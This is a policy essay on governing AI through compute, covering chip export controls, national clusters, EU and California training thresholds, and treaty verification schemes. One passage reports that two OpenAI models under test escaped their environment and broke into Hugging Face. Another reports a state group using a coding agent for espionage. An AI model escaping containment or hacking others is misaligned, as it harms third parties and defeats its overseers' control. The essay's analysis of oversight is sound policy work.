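JUPITER runs on Nvidia chips, as do most of the other public machines in the comparison. The US government licenses exports of such chips, which gives it some influence over who can train large models. European and American lawmakers have also set training compute thresholds in their AI laws to determine which models come under safety rules.

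### Why compute became a target

The standard argument for governing AI through compute comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone can easily copy public data and algorithms, but accelerators are physical goods. Officials can detect a large cluster by its big building and heavy electricity use, and they can count its chips. Sellers can refuse to supply particular buyers, and there are very few sellers to regulate, since Nvidia designs most of the leading accelerators and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Governments can therefore use compute to see who is building what, favor some projects over others, and enforce rules by cutting off supply. Sastry and colleagues also warn that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

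National clusters do not change most of this. A public machine usually has a budget, a tender and a published chip count, so it is often easier to find than a company's data center. Sharing a machine does not make the supply chain any less concentrated. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) treats EuroHPC as an example of computing power held in common, but names the compute bottleneck as a constraint on such projects.

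The ability to exclude a buyer weakens most, because a seller can refuse a chip only before delivering it. CSCS already has its 10,752 accelerators, and a foreign government could hardly take them back. Chips are still easy to count, but the count is a weaker guide to what a team can build, because better methods keep raising the capability that a given number of chips can produce.

### What Washington can do to a national cluster

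American export law covers some goods made abroad with American technology, so the US government can require a license for chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi. A license can limit the number of chips, name the permitted users and attach conditions. The US government has done all three in the Gulf, but the license exemption for Emirati government agencies does not limit the size of the models they train, though a future license could.

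In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, including Switzerland, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, while exempting 18 close allies. The usual cap was about 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027. A country that put its whole quota in one tightly coupled cluster could still have done a frontier-scale training run, performing 10^26 FLOP in 78 days at 30% utilization. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

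Washington can also restrict who uses a cluster remotely. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. Since November 2026, advanced chips have needed an American license if a data center uses them to supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. An operator in Malaysia or Finland therefore has to know who its customers are. The rule does not restrict a host government's own training, but it could slow national projects indirectly. Most of these projects adapt open-weight models, and the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which may now have less compute to train new ones.

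Location checks would help to enforce such licenses. One method times how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. A few servers in the region could confirm that a chip delivered to Abu Dhabi had not moved to China, as long as nobody could copy the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers. The check works against smuggling, but it doesn't show what the chip is computing, so a government could pass it while training a large model at the promised location.

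A cluster also depends on its supplier after delivery, as CSCS found when it needed Nvidia to fix a driver. Losing that support would degrade the cluster gradually. If Nvidia ended all support and a tenth of the remaining accelerators failed each year, the cluster would lose about 27% of its accelerators in three years. The rest could keep training models with the software already installed.

Washington could act much faster where an American company runs the machine. CNAS lists Oracle as the operator of Abu Dhabi's government cloud, which has 4,000 Blackwell chips. If the US government ordered Oracle to stop, the emirate might keep the chips but lose, within days, the people and software that run them.

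### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to finished models. It directed Anthropic to obtain licenses before providing its two most advanced models, probably Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. As Woodward and Rogoyski explain, this included foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy.

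The reported reason was the models' hacking ability. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic had said that a preview version of its strongest model, working alone, found critical flaws in all the major browsers and operating systems. Seven months before the directive, Anthropic had also disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about thirty organizations, with the agent doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

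The department first authorized release to specific trusted partners, according to a note from that month by the law firm Mayer Brown, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite. By November Anthropic was offering a successor, Fable 5.2, to the public, so the worldwide withdrawal did not last.

The episode still gave supporters of national AI a concrete example. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is a privilege the producing country can withdraw in days, even from allies. The University of Bristol cited the withdrawal when it presented Lumen Sovereign. The directive's effect on what governments buy is less clear. About half of the projects CNAS has added since January 2026 have no disclosed foreign partner, but its data end in June, so the directive can explain little of that.

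Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store open-weight models, negotiate guarantees of access, and share capacity with their neighbors. A country that buys chips to run a stored model still depends on the Commerce Department, which also licenses chips. CNAS argues that a national data center only moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

The move still offers some protection, because a ministry with its own accelerators and a downloaded model could keep working for years after a dispute began. Anthropic could disable a model everywhere at once, whereas Nvidia has said that its chips contain no remote kill switch.

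### The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can rebut the presumption and avoid these duties by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Act applies to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer trained them.

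California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) traces that number to a 2023 order by President Biden, when no model on the market had reached it. New York and Illinois have since adopted California's definition. New York originally also covered distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model, but dropped them in March 2026.

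California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the compute total, and it treats integer operations the same as floating-point ones. Companies that cross the threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a report on each model they release and a plan for managing catastrophic risks (those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage). Developers that meet only the compute test publish a high-level report, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

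The table compares some national models with both thresholds. Most of the figures cover pretraining only.

| Model or target | Training compute | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 67% | 6.7% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, including the original run | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 76% | 7.6% |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 20% | 2.0% |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea) | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 15% | 1.5% |
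| K2-Horizon (UAE) | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 21% | 2.1% |
| Matching a year-old frontier model | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 170% | 17% |

The Swiss team would have crossed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP if it had trained its model on 50% more text. The Korean models are much further below the threshold, even though they are better at mathematics. K2-Horizon is the hardest case for regulators, because it is only about a year behind the frontier on some tests but used about a fifth of that much compute. Motif 3, the other national model with a good claim to be near the frontier, also used less than 10^25 FLOP.

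These totals depend more on the teams' choices than on the machines' limits. At 30% utilization, a single run would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 17 days on JUPITER, about 36 days on Alps, or more than eight months on SK Telecom's cluster.

Adapting an existing model takes far less compute. The week of reinforcement learning on a Kimi-sized model described earlier would take 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Under SB 53, the original training run counts toward whether a model is a frontier model, but a person is a frontier developer only if they themselves have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. On a plain reading, a ministry that fine-tuned someone else's 10^26 FLOP model would have no duties under the law.

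Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the California legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may then require more legislation.

### Anthropic's case for a lower threshold

Sam McCandlish drew a similar conclusion when Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes his argument that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms, so a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP can leave out very capable models. He also says AI systems are taking over more of the research on algorithms, which could speed up progress without larger training runs. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much it accelerates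 research, as well as the size of its training run.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, although a company that already publishes safety plans may find new duties easier to meet than its rivals would.

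One of McCandlish's examples is less convincing. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. McCandlish says the incident was not covered by regulation because the rules rely on the 10^26 threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California found the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which concerns the incident rather than the size of the model. OpenAI has since asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If the gap was in the rules on incidents and testing, a lower compute threshold would not have closed it.

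The existing threshold may also still cover the most dangerous models. In reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods have since become about three times as efficient, so a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. But at the sixfold annual gain estimated earlier, the requirement would fall below 10^25 in about fifteen months, so either threshold would need regular revision.

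For national clusters, Anthropic's restriction to large developers may matter more than the compute threshold. If "large" means what it does in SB 53, a public laboratory with little revenue would avoid the heavier duties no matter how much compute it used.

### Objections to compute thresholds

The Center for Data Innovation objects that thresholds impose a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk. It cites Epoch AI's projections of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold of 10^25 would include more models, and sooner. Those projections may be too high, since outsiders overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, but the number of models above the threshold will probably still grow. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* credits SB 53's compute and revenue tests with giving the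 law a clear, limited scope, though it also says the definition could be improved. Exempting small developers removes much of the burden, but it also exempts any small team that builds something dangerous.

Another problem is that a model's abilities depend on more than the compute in its own training run. SB 53 counts the compute used for reinforcement learning but not the compute a reasoning model uses to answer each question. A model can also gain abilities if its developer distills a larger model or trains on its output, as the K2-Horizon team did with synthetic text. California's expert report of June 2025 found fixed thresholds both too narrow and too broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. Under the report's approach, a small model that helps design malware would get scrutiny, while a large one that only analyzes business data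 might not.

Judging models by capability would fit the risk better than judging them by compute, but a developer can estimate compute before training a model and cannot fully test its capabilities by then. The California Department of Technology must weigh this tradeoff when it recommends, by 1 January 2027, whether to change SB 53's definitions. The law directs it to aim for definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

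Compute is hard for outsiders to verify. Nesov had estimated from prices and hardware that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he considered a figure about a quarter as large, which would put them below California's threshold. If a well-informed outsider can be that far off, a developer could probably understate its total without anyone noticing. It might leave out an earlier stage of training, or the compute behind a larger model that supplied the training data. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risks while giving government bodies the means to check it. Those checks depend on officials having access to the training records.

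A run cannot use more compute than its chips can supply, so the size of a cluster provides a simple check. At peak speed, 1,024 H100s could perform 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months. An official who knew the chip count and the dates could therefore rule out a 10^26 FLOP run on that cluster without seeing any records. The check is less useful for JUPITER, which is large enough to cross either threshold.

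California may come to rely less on thresholds. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also order a dangerous model shut down and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. Such rules could apply to a company that trained a model with 10^24 FLOP, but California would have little power over a foreign government that trained and kept a model within its own borders.

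### Whether more clusters mean less control

National clusters could make AI harder to control, because each one lets another government train or adapt models under its own laws. But their owners depend on licensed American chips, so the clusters could also extend American control.

The argument that the United States has control is strongest for governments that want to stay near the frontier. If the compute used in leading training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, these governments have to keep buying accelerators, and Washington can threaten to block the next delivery. The United Arab Emirates accepted American conditions to keep its supply, and few governments have an alternative.

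A threat to cut off future chips takes time to work, however, and a training run can be short. If a team used all of JUPITER for the 28-day run described earlier, the US government would have a month to notice the run and persuade the German government to stop it. Halting deliveries would not interrupt the run, and afterward the team would have the weights. The prospect of losing future chips might deter a government from starting, but it would be a weaker deterrent for a government that wanted a single strong model than for one that planned to compete every year.

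American control also does not necessarily make AI development safer. Washington's chip rules have mostly concerned who gets the chips and whether China benefits. The exemption for Emirati agencies does not require them to test the models they train. More clusters could give the United States more influence over other governments while more training takes place outside laws like SB 53. The June directive gave allies a reason to reduce their dependence on the United States, so Washington may weaken its influence by using it abruptly.

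How quickly the US government could stop a training run depends on who operates the machine. In Abu Dhabi, an order to Oracle might shut down the government cloud within days. In Switzerland, where CSCS runs Alps itself, the US government would have to persuade the Swiss to stop the run or wait for the hardware to wear out.

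## Verifying an agreement when more states can train

No international limit on frontier training exists, and one would need the consent of states such as Switzerland and Germany, which run their own large machines. At their May 2026 summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists this agreement among the summit's main results but describes the talks as vulnerable to disputes over intent, access and verification. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against treating the talks as an arms-control negotiation.

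The tools for checking compliance are also incomplete. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

### What inspectors would have to establish

To verify a limit on frontier training, inspectors would need to know where accelerators are and how many share a fast network. A count alone would not show how many can work on one model. JUPITER's 24,000 accelerators all can, while India's 38,000 subsidized accelerators belong to more than a dozen companies in different cities. Inspectors would also need some evidence of whether the chips are training a model or running one, because the same chips can do both.

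| Tool | What it can establish | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each accelerator and where it should be | Sellers and customs offices hold parts of the data; no international registry exists |
| Satellite, permit and power data | Where large sites are and roughly how big they are | In use, with large gaps |
| Site inspection | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | Feasible wherever the host agrees; no AI treaty requires it |
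| Workload records | Which jobs ran and for how long | Operators keep many such records; international audits are a proposal |
| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location, or evidence of how its owner uses it | Early stage |

The small number of suppliers makes a chip registry easier to run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the international control list for nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield would give each advanced chip a unique number, record every change of owner, and send auditors to check a random sample.

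Satellite data works best for very large sites, but Epoch AI's survey covered less than half of the world's AI compute. A cluster as energy-efficient as JUPITER that could perform 10^26 FLOP in six months would draw about 17 megawatts. One a sixth of that size would draw about 3 megawatts and be much harder to tell apart from an ordinary data center.

On-site inspectors can fill many of these gaps without new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that they could question staff, examine the hardware and compare it with digital records, which would make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide. On-chip mechanisms could reduce the number of visits. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to random chips. A chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor does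 not learn what it is computing.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and other researchers from the US, China and elsewhere distinguish verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and judge that the mechanisms vary in maturity. The think tank IFP still lists hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data center among its recommendations to the US government. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' compute without their cooperation.

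Most public clusters would be easy to check in some respects. UKRI awards time on Isambard-AI in GPU-hours to named projects, so much of the workload accounting already exists. But an international agreement can rely on the American government to police American companies, whereas a state that owns a cluster also writes and enforces the law there, so it would be policing itself if it ran a secret project. Belfield proposes an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The new agency would monitor how well each country enforces its own rules, and states that failed its checks could not import advanced chips.

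### Accounting for compute by use

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose slowing AI development by limiting how much of a company's compute goes to making models more capable. Each company would log every job with its GPU-hours, user, model and data. It would then convert GPU-hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and estimate how many chips were idle. It would publish the totals about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

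The limit is a share of total compute, not a FLOP threshold. In one of Dean and Larsen's examples, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research without pacing. With pacing, it uses 20% for capabilities research and 51% for serving customers. Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities research is hard to separate from other research. They also think their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat.

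If that means 6% of all compute, the error is large compared with a single training run. A company with a million H100-equivalents could use 6% of them to perform about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP a year at 30% utilization. The method can therefore show that a company has cut back its research, but it is less suited to ruling out a single run.

Dean and Larsen proposed their method for companies, which would at first publish the figures under California's SB 53. If ten or twenty states with large clusters adopted it, the 20% share would be a poor limit, because most of their machines' time goes to other science. A fifth of JUPITER's annual compute is about 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice what a team with the latest methods needs to match a year-old frontier model. An agreement between states would also need an absolute compute limit for each cluster or training run.

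### A cap of sixteen accelerators

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards advanced AI as an extinction risk. It sets very low absolute limits, which are meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to make it safe.

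| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training above 10^22 FLOP but below these limits | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Holding more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

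At 30% utilization, 16 H100s would need almost seven years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the cap this low partly because better algorithms make small clusters more capable. They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so the largest safe unmonitored cluster shrinks at the same rate. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP today, 16 H100s could train it in six months once the compute needed had fallen threefold a year for about six and a half years, or sixfold a year for about four. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms, though inspecting research is harder and more intrusive than inspecting chips.

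The draft would end most national pretraining from scratch. Apertus, ALIA-40B, A.X K1 and K2-Horizon all took more than 10^24 FLOP. A smaller model such as TildeOpen would need approval. The week of 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP reinforcement learning on a Kimi-sized model could go ahead under monitoring. Governments could also keep running approved models on their machines.

Its cap would also cover many more sites than the famous clusters. CNAS counts about 109 government infrastructure projects with budgets of at least $2 million, which is four times what Scher and colleagues estimate 16 H100s cost. Most of those projects would probably need monitoring once they were running, as would many university and company server rooms.

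The draft assumes that the United States and China lead a coalition and persuade or pressure nearly everyone else to join. At first they are the only members of the executive council, and each has a veto. If ten or twenty other states had large clusters, they would have good reason to demand seats. The technical body's chief can tighten a threshold in an emergency, but the council must approve the change within thirty days. Each new veto would make that approval harder to get, while falling compute requirements would mean that thresholds needed frequent changes.

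Leaving those states out would be worse. Scher and colleagues expect that an American and Chinese halt without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The Emirati K2-Horizon was only about a year behind the frontier on some tests. But it was trained partly on text written by stronger models, which would stop improving under a halt.

### Plan A

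AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a less restrictive deal, called Plan A, in a fourteen-year scenario. The United States and China intervene before companies can build superintelligence in 2030 and delay it until 2040. According to a short summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the two countries track 98.5% of AI chips through audited sites, allow rapid growth in the early 2030s, and pause in the mid-2030s at models as able as human geniuses while researchers work on alignment. The plan estimates that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and assumes that anyone would need about ten years to build up compute that inspectors cannot track.

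Under Plan A, a consortium of countries limits growth in the production of computing power to fourfold a year, according to a provision quoted in the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. The plan does not rely on a fixed training threshold. It also makes AI research public. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan Not a Forecast* that the plan lets many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier because it assumes the most dangerous progress still needs large data centers and scarce chips.

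Publishing the research would help national teams a great deal, because their methods are often out of date. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, replacing year-old methods with the latest ones helps a team as much as having six times as many chips. If the agreement included only two powers, governments could expect to find most of the important clusters in two countries. But if it included twenty, publishing would give the best methods to every owner of a big machine, and governments would be relying on inspectors to watch them all.

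The tracking target also leaves some chips unaccounted for. The world had about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is about 257,000, more than ten times JUPITER's total. Many of these would be in small groups that could not train a large model together by standard methods. But an inspectorate would still need good information about who holds the missing chips, especially if they were concentrated in a few countries.

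Plan A's critics mostly question what happens after inspectors find a possible violation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan makes compute visible without saying how governments would decide what to do next. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that taking several days to detect a violation could be too slow if AI systems were by then speeding up their own development. Both problems get worse with more parties, since more governments would have to interpret the same ambiguous evidence and agree on a response.

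### How many clusters a cap would cover

An example shows how quickly the number of relevant states could grow. Suppose an agreement covers every cluster that can train a model with some dangerous capability within six months, and this training initially takes 10^26 FLOP. At 30% utilization, the initial cap is about 21,400 H100-equivalents. The table applies the cap to one cluster in each of nine states: JUPITER, Alps, Abu Dhabi's government cloud, Isambard-AI, LUMI, MareNostrum 5, Sarvam's award in India, SK Telecom's A.X K1 cluster and Poland's Helios.

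| Years after the start | Compute needed, falling sixfold a year | Cap in H100-equivalents | Clusters above the cap | Clusters below | Clusters above if compute falls threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 21,400 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,600 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 590 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 99 | 9 | 0 | 8 |

In the first year the number above the cap rises from one to seven, without anyone buying more chips. Companies' clusters also count, because the need for inspection depends on a machine's size, regardless of who owns it. Including the United States, China and the company sites in Australia, Britain, Indonesia and Norway, at least seven states would have machines to inspect at the start and at least twelve a year later.

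The owner of a cluster above the cap may still be unable to train the dangerous model. The Apertus team had thousands of accelerators for months and finished well behind the frontier. But inspectors can count chips much more easily than judge a team's skill, so a cautious agreement would cover the cluster anyway.

An agreement with more parties is also more likely to be broken by at least one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable state has a 2% chance of breaking it in any year, independently of the others. With n states, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.98^n, which is 4% a year for two states, 18% for ten and 33% for twenty. The states would not be fully independent, since one violation could provoke others. Violations would also differ in importance, and one on a machine like Helios would matter far less than one at a company with a million accelerators.

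Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons outside it. They think a treaty on superintelligence could not allow even one such exception. For a government that agrees, every additional state with a large cluster is a serious problem, but an agreement meant only to slow the leading companies could still work with several states outside it.

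### The debate after Anthropic's disclosure

Such proposals usually assume that dangerous models need a great deal of compute. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, lists necessity first among the properties that make compute useful for verification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, bases its recommended treaty on a compute threshold. Belfield expected training runs to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, a scale that only a few giant companies and states could have managed. He wrote that the case for his proposed institutions would weaken if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced.

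Anthropic's disclosure therefore alarmed some supporters of such agreements. One commenter, backslashN, called it really bad news for frameworks that verify compute. On backslashN's reading, Plan A could safely publish algorithms only because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to use them, and unmonitored clusters might soon be big enough, or might be already. Another commenter in the thread, 2001zhaozhao, argued that frontier models need less compute than people thought and that algorithms may be easier to improve. The commenter concluded that covert projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

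Vladimir Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov estimated that matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and that matching Fable 5.2 would take more.

The reply is reasonable, but a higher compute requirement only delays the problem. If the dangerous capability takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26, the starting cap in the example rises to 64,200 H100-equivalents, and none of the nine clusters reaches it. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the requirement falls back to 10^26 after about seven months. If it starts at 10^27, the delay is about fifteen months. Slower algorithmic progress would extend these delays, and a real slowdown of the leading companies might cause it, because they do much of the research. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese developers have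 weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. The same applies to national teams that train on text from foreign models.

Some developers have looked for a measure other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Because loss measures only pretraining, it would not reflect what a state gained by applying reinforcement learning to a downloaded model. Inspectors would also need access to the model itself, which is much more sensitive than a chip count.

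### How wider distribution could help

An agreement might also work better if more states could train large models. Inspectors need to know what a normal training run looks like, and today most people who know this work for American or Chinese companies. The engineers who trained Apertus on Alps have learned how jobs fail, how often a team restarts them and how much computing time a project loses, so they could judge whether an operator's records made sense. An inspectorate with Swiss, Korean and Emirati staff would depend less on experts from the two countries it most needed to check.

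States with their own machines would also have a stake in the rules. A government that has to open its cluster to inspectors has a reason to insist that inspections are fair and protect legitimate secrets. It can also offer access to its own site in return for access to others', while a state with no cluster can only ask for restraint. Having more such states involved could make an agreement seem less like a way for two leaders to keep everyone else out, though it could equally give more governments an interest in weak rules.

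Public machines could also be neutral places to test inspection methods. IT之家 reports that, according to Sam McCandlish, publishing Anthropic's compute figures hurts the company competitively, and laboratories usually keep such figures secret. CSCS has much less to protect, since the Apertus team publishes its data and code. American and Chinese inspectors could practice on a training run on Alps, compare their conclusions with the true records, and learn how often they raised false alarms before either country admitted them to a company's site.

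However, none of these benefits requires a frontier-scale cluster. Engineers can learn to run and inspect a training job on a few hundred or a few thousand accelerators, and a test site could be even smaller. The benefits are therefore a better argument for research machines and independent expertise than for ten more clusters the size of JUPITER.

### One shared project instead of many

Governments could also reduce the number of frontier projects by pooling their own. The most developed plan for countries other than the United States and China is the *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from an Oxford University group, which calls on mid-sized economies to build advanced AI together. It lists 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025, 231,000 in China, and 79,000 in the rest of the G7 group of large economies. These figures add up to less than a tenth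 of the estimated world total, so they must leave out most of the world's chips, but they give an idea of the gap between countries in large clusters.

At 30% utilization, 79,000 H100-equivalents would take 49 days to perform 10^26 FLOP if they worked as one cluster. They are spread across six countries, so the partners would need low-communication training or a new shared site. A summary of the plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, says existing and planned machines could probably produce frontier models in the next few years, but keeping up would take significantly more investment. It expresses more confidence about people, noting that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers have ties to such countries.

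Belfield prefers a project led by the United States, in which allied governments and companies would jointly train frontier models at highly secure facilities. The partners would begin with a pilot, invest more if it worked, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Members would get access to advanced chips. The arrangement would suit states that already depend on American licenses, but it would leave the United States with most of the control that many of them bought national clusters to escape.

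How a shared project affects verification depends largely on whether it replaces national ones. If ten states close their own frontier programs and send staff to one site, inspectors have one large training operation to watch, and every partner has people inside who would notice a prohibited run. If the ten keep their programs and add a joint one, inspectors have eleven to watch. A successful joint project could also give the United States and China another competitor and make them less willing to slow down.

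States that use their clusters mainly for science and for running existing models would lose the least from pooling. Under most of these proposals, they could keep their machines for that work and would give up only the right to do very large training runs alone, which few of them have tried. South Korea and the Emirates would lose more, because their national teams are already close to the frontier and a shared project might have room for only some of those people.
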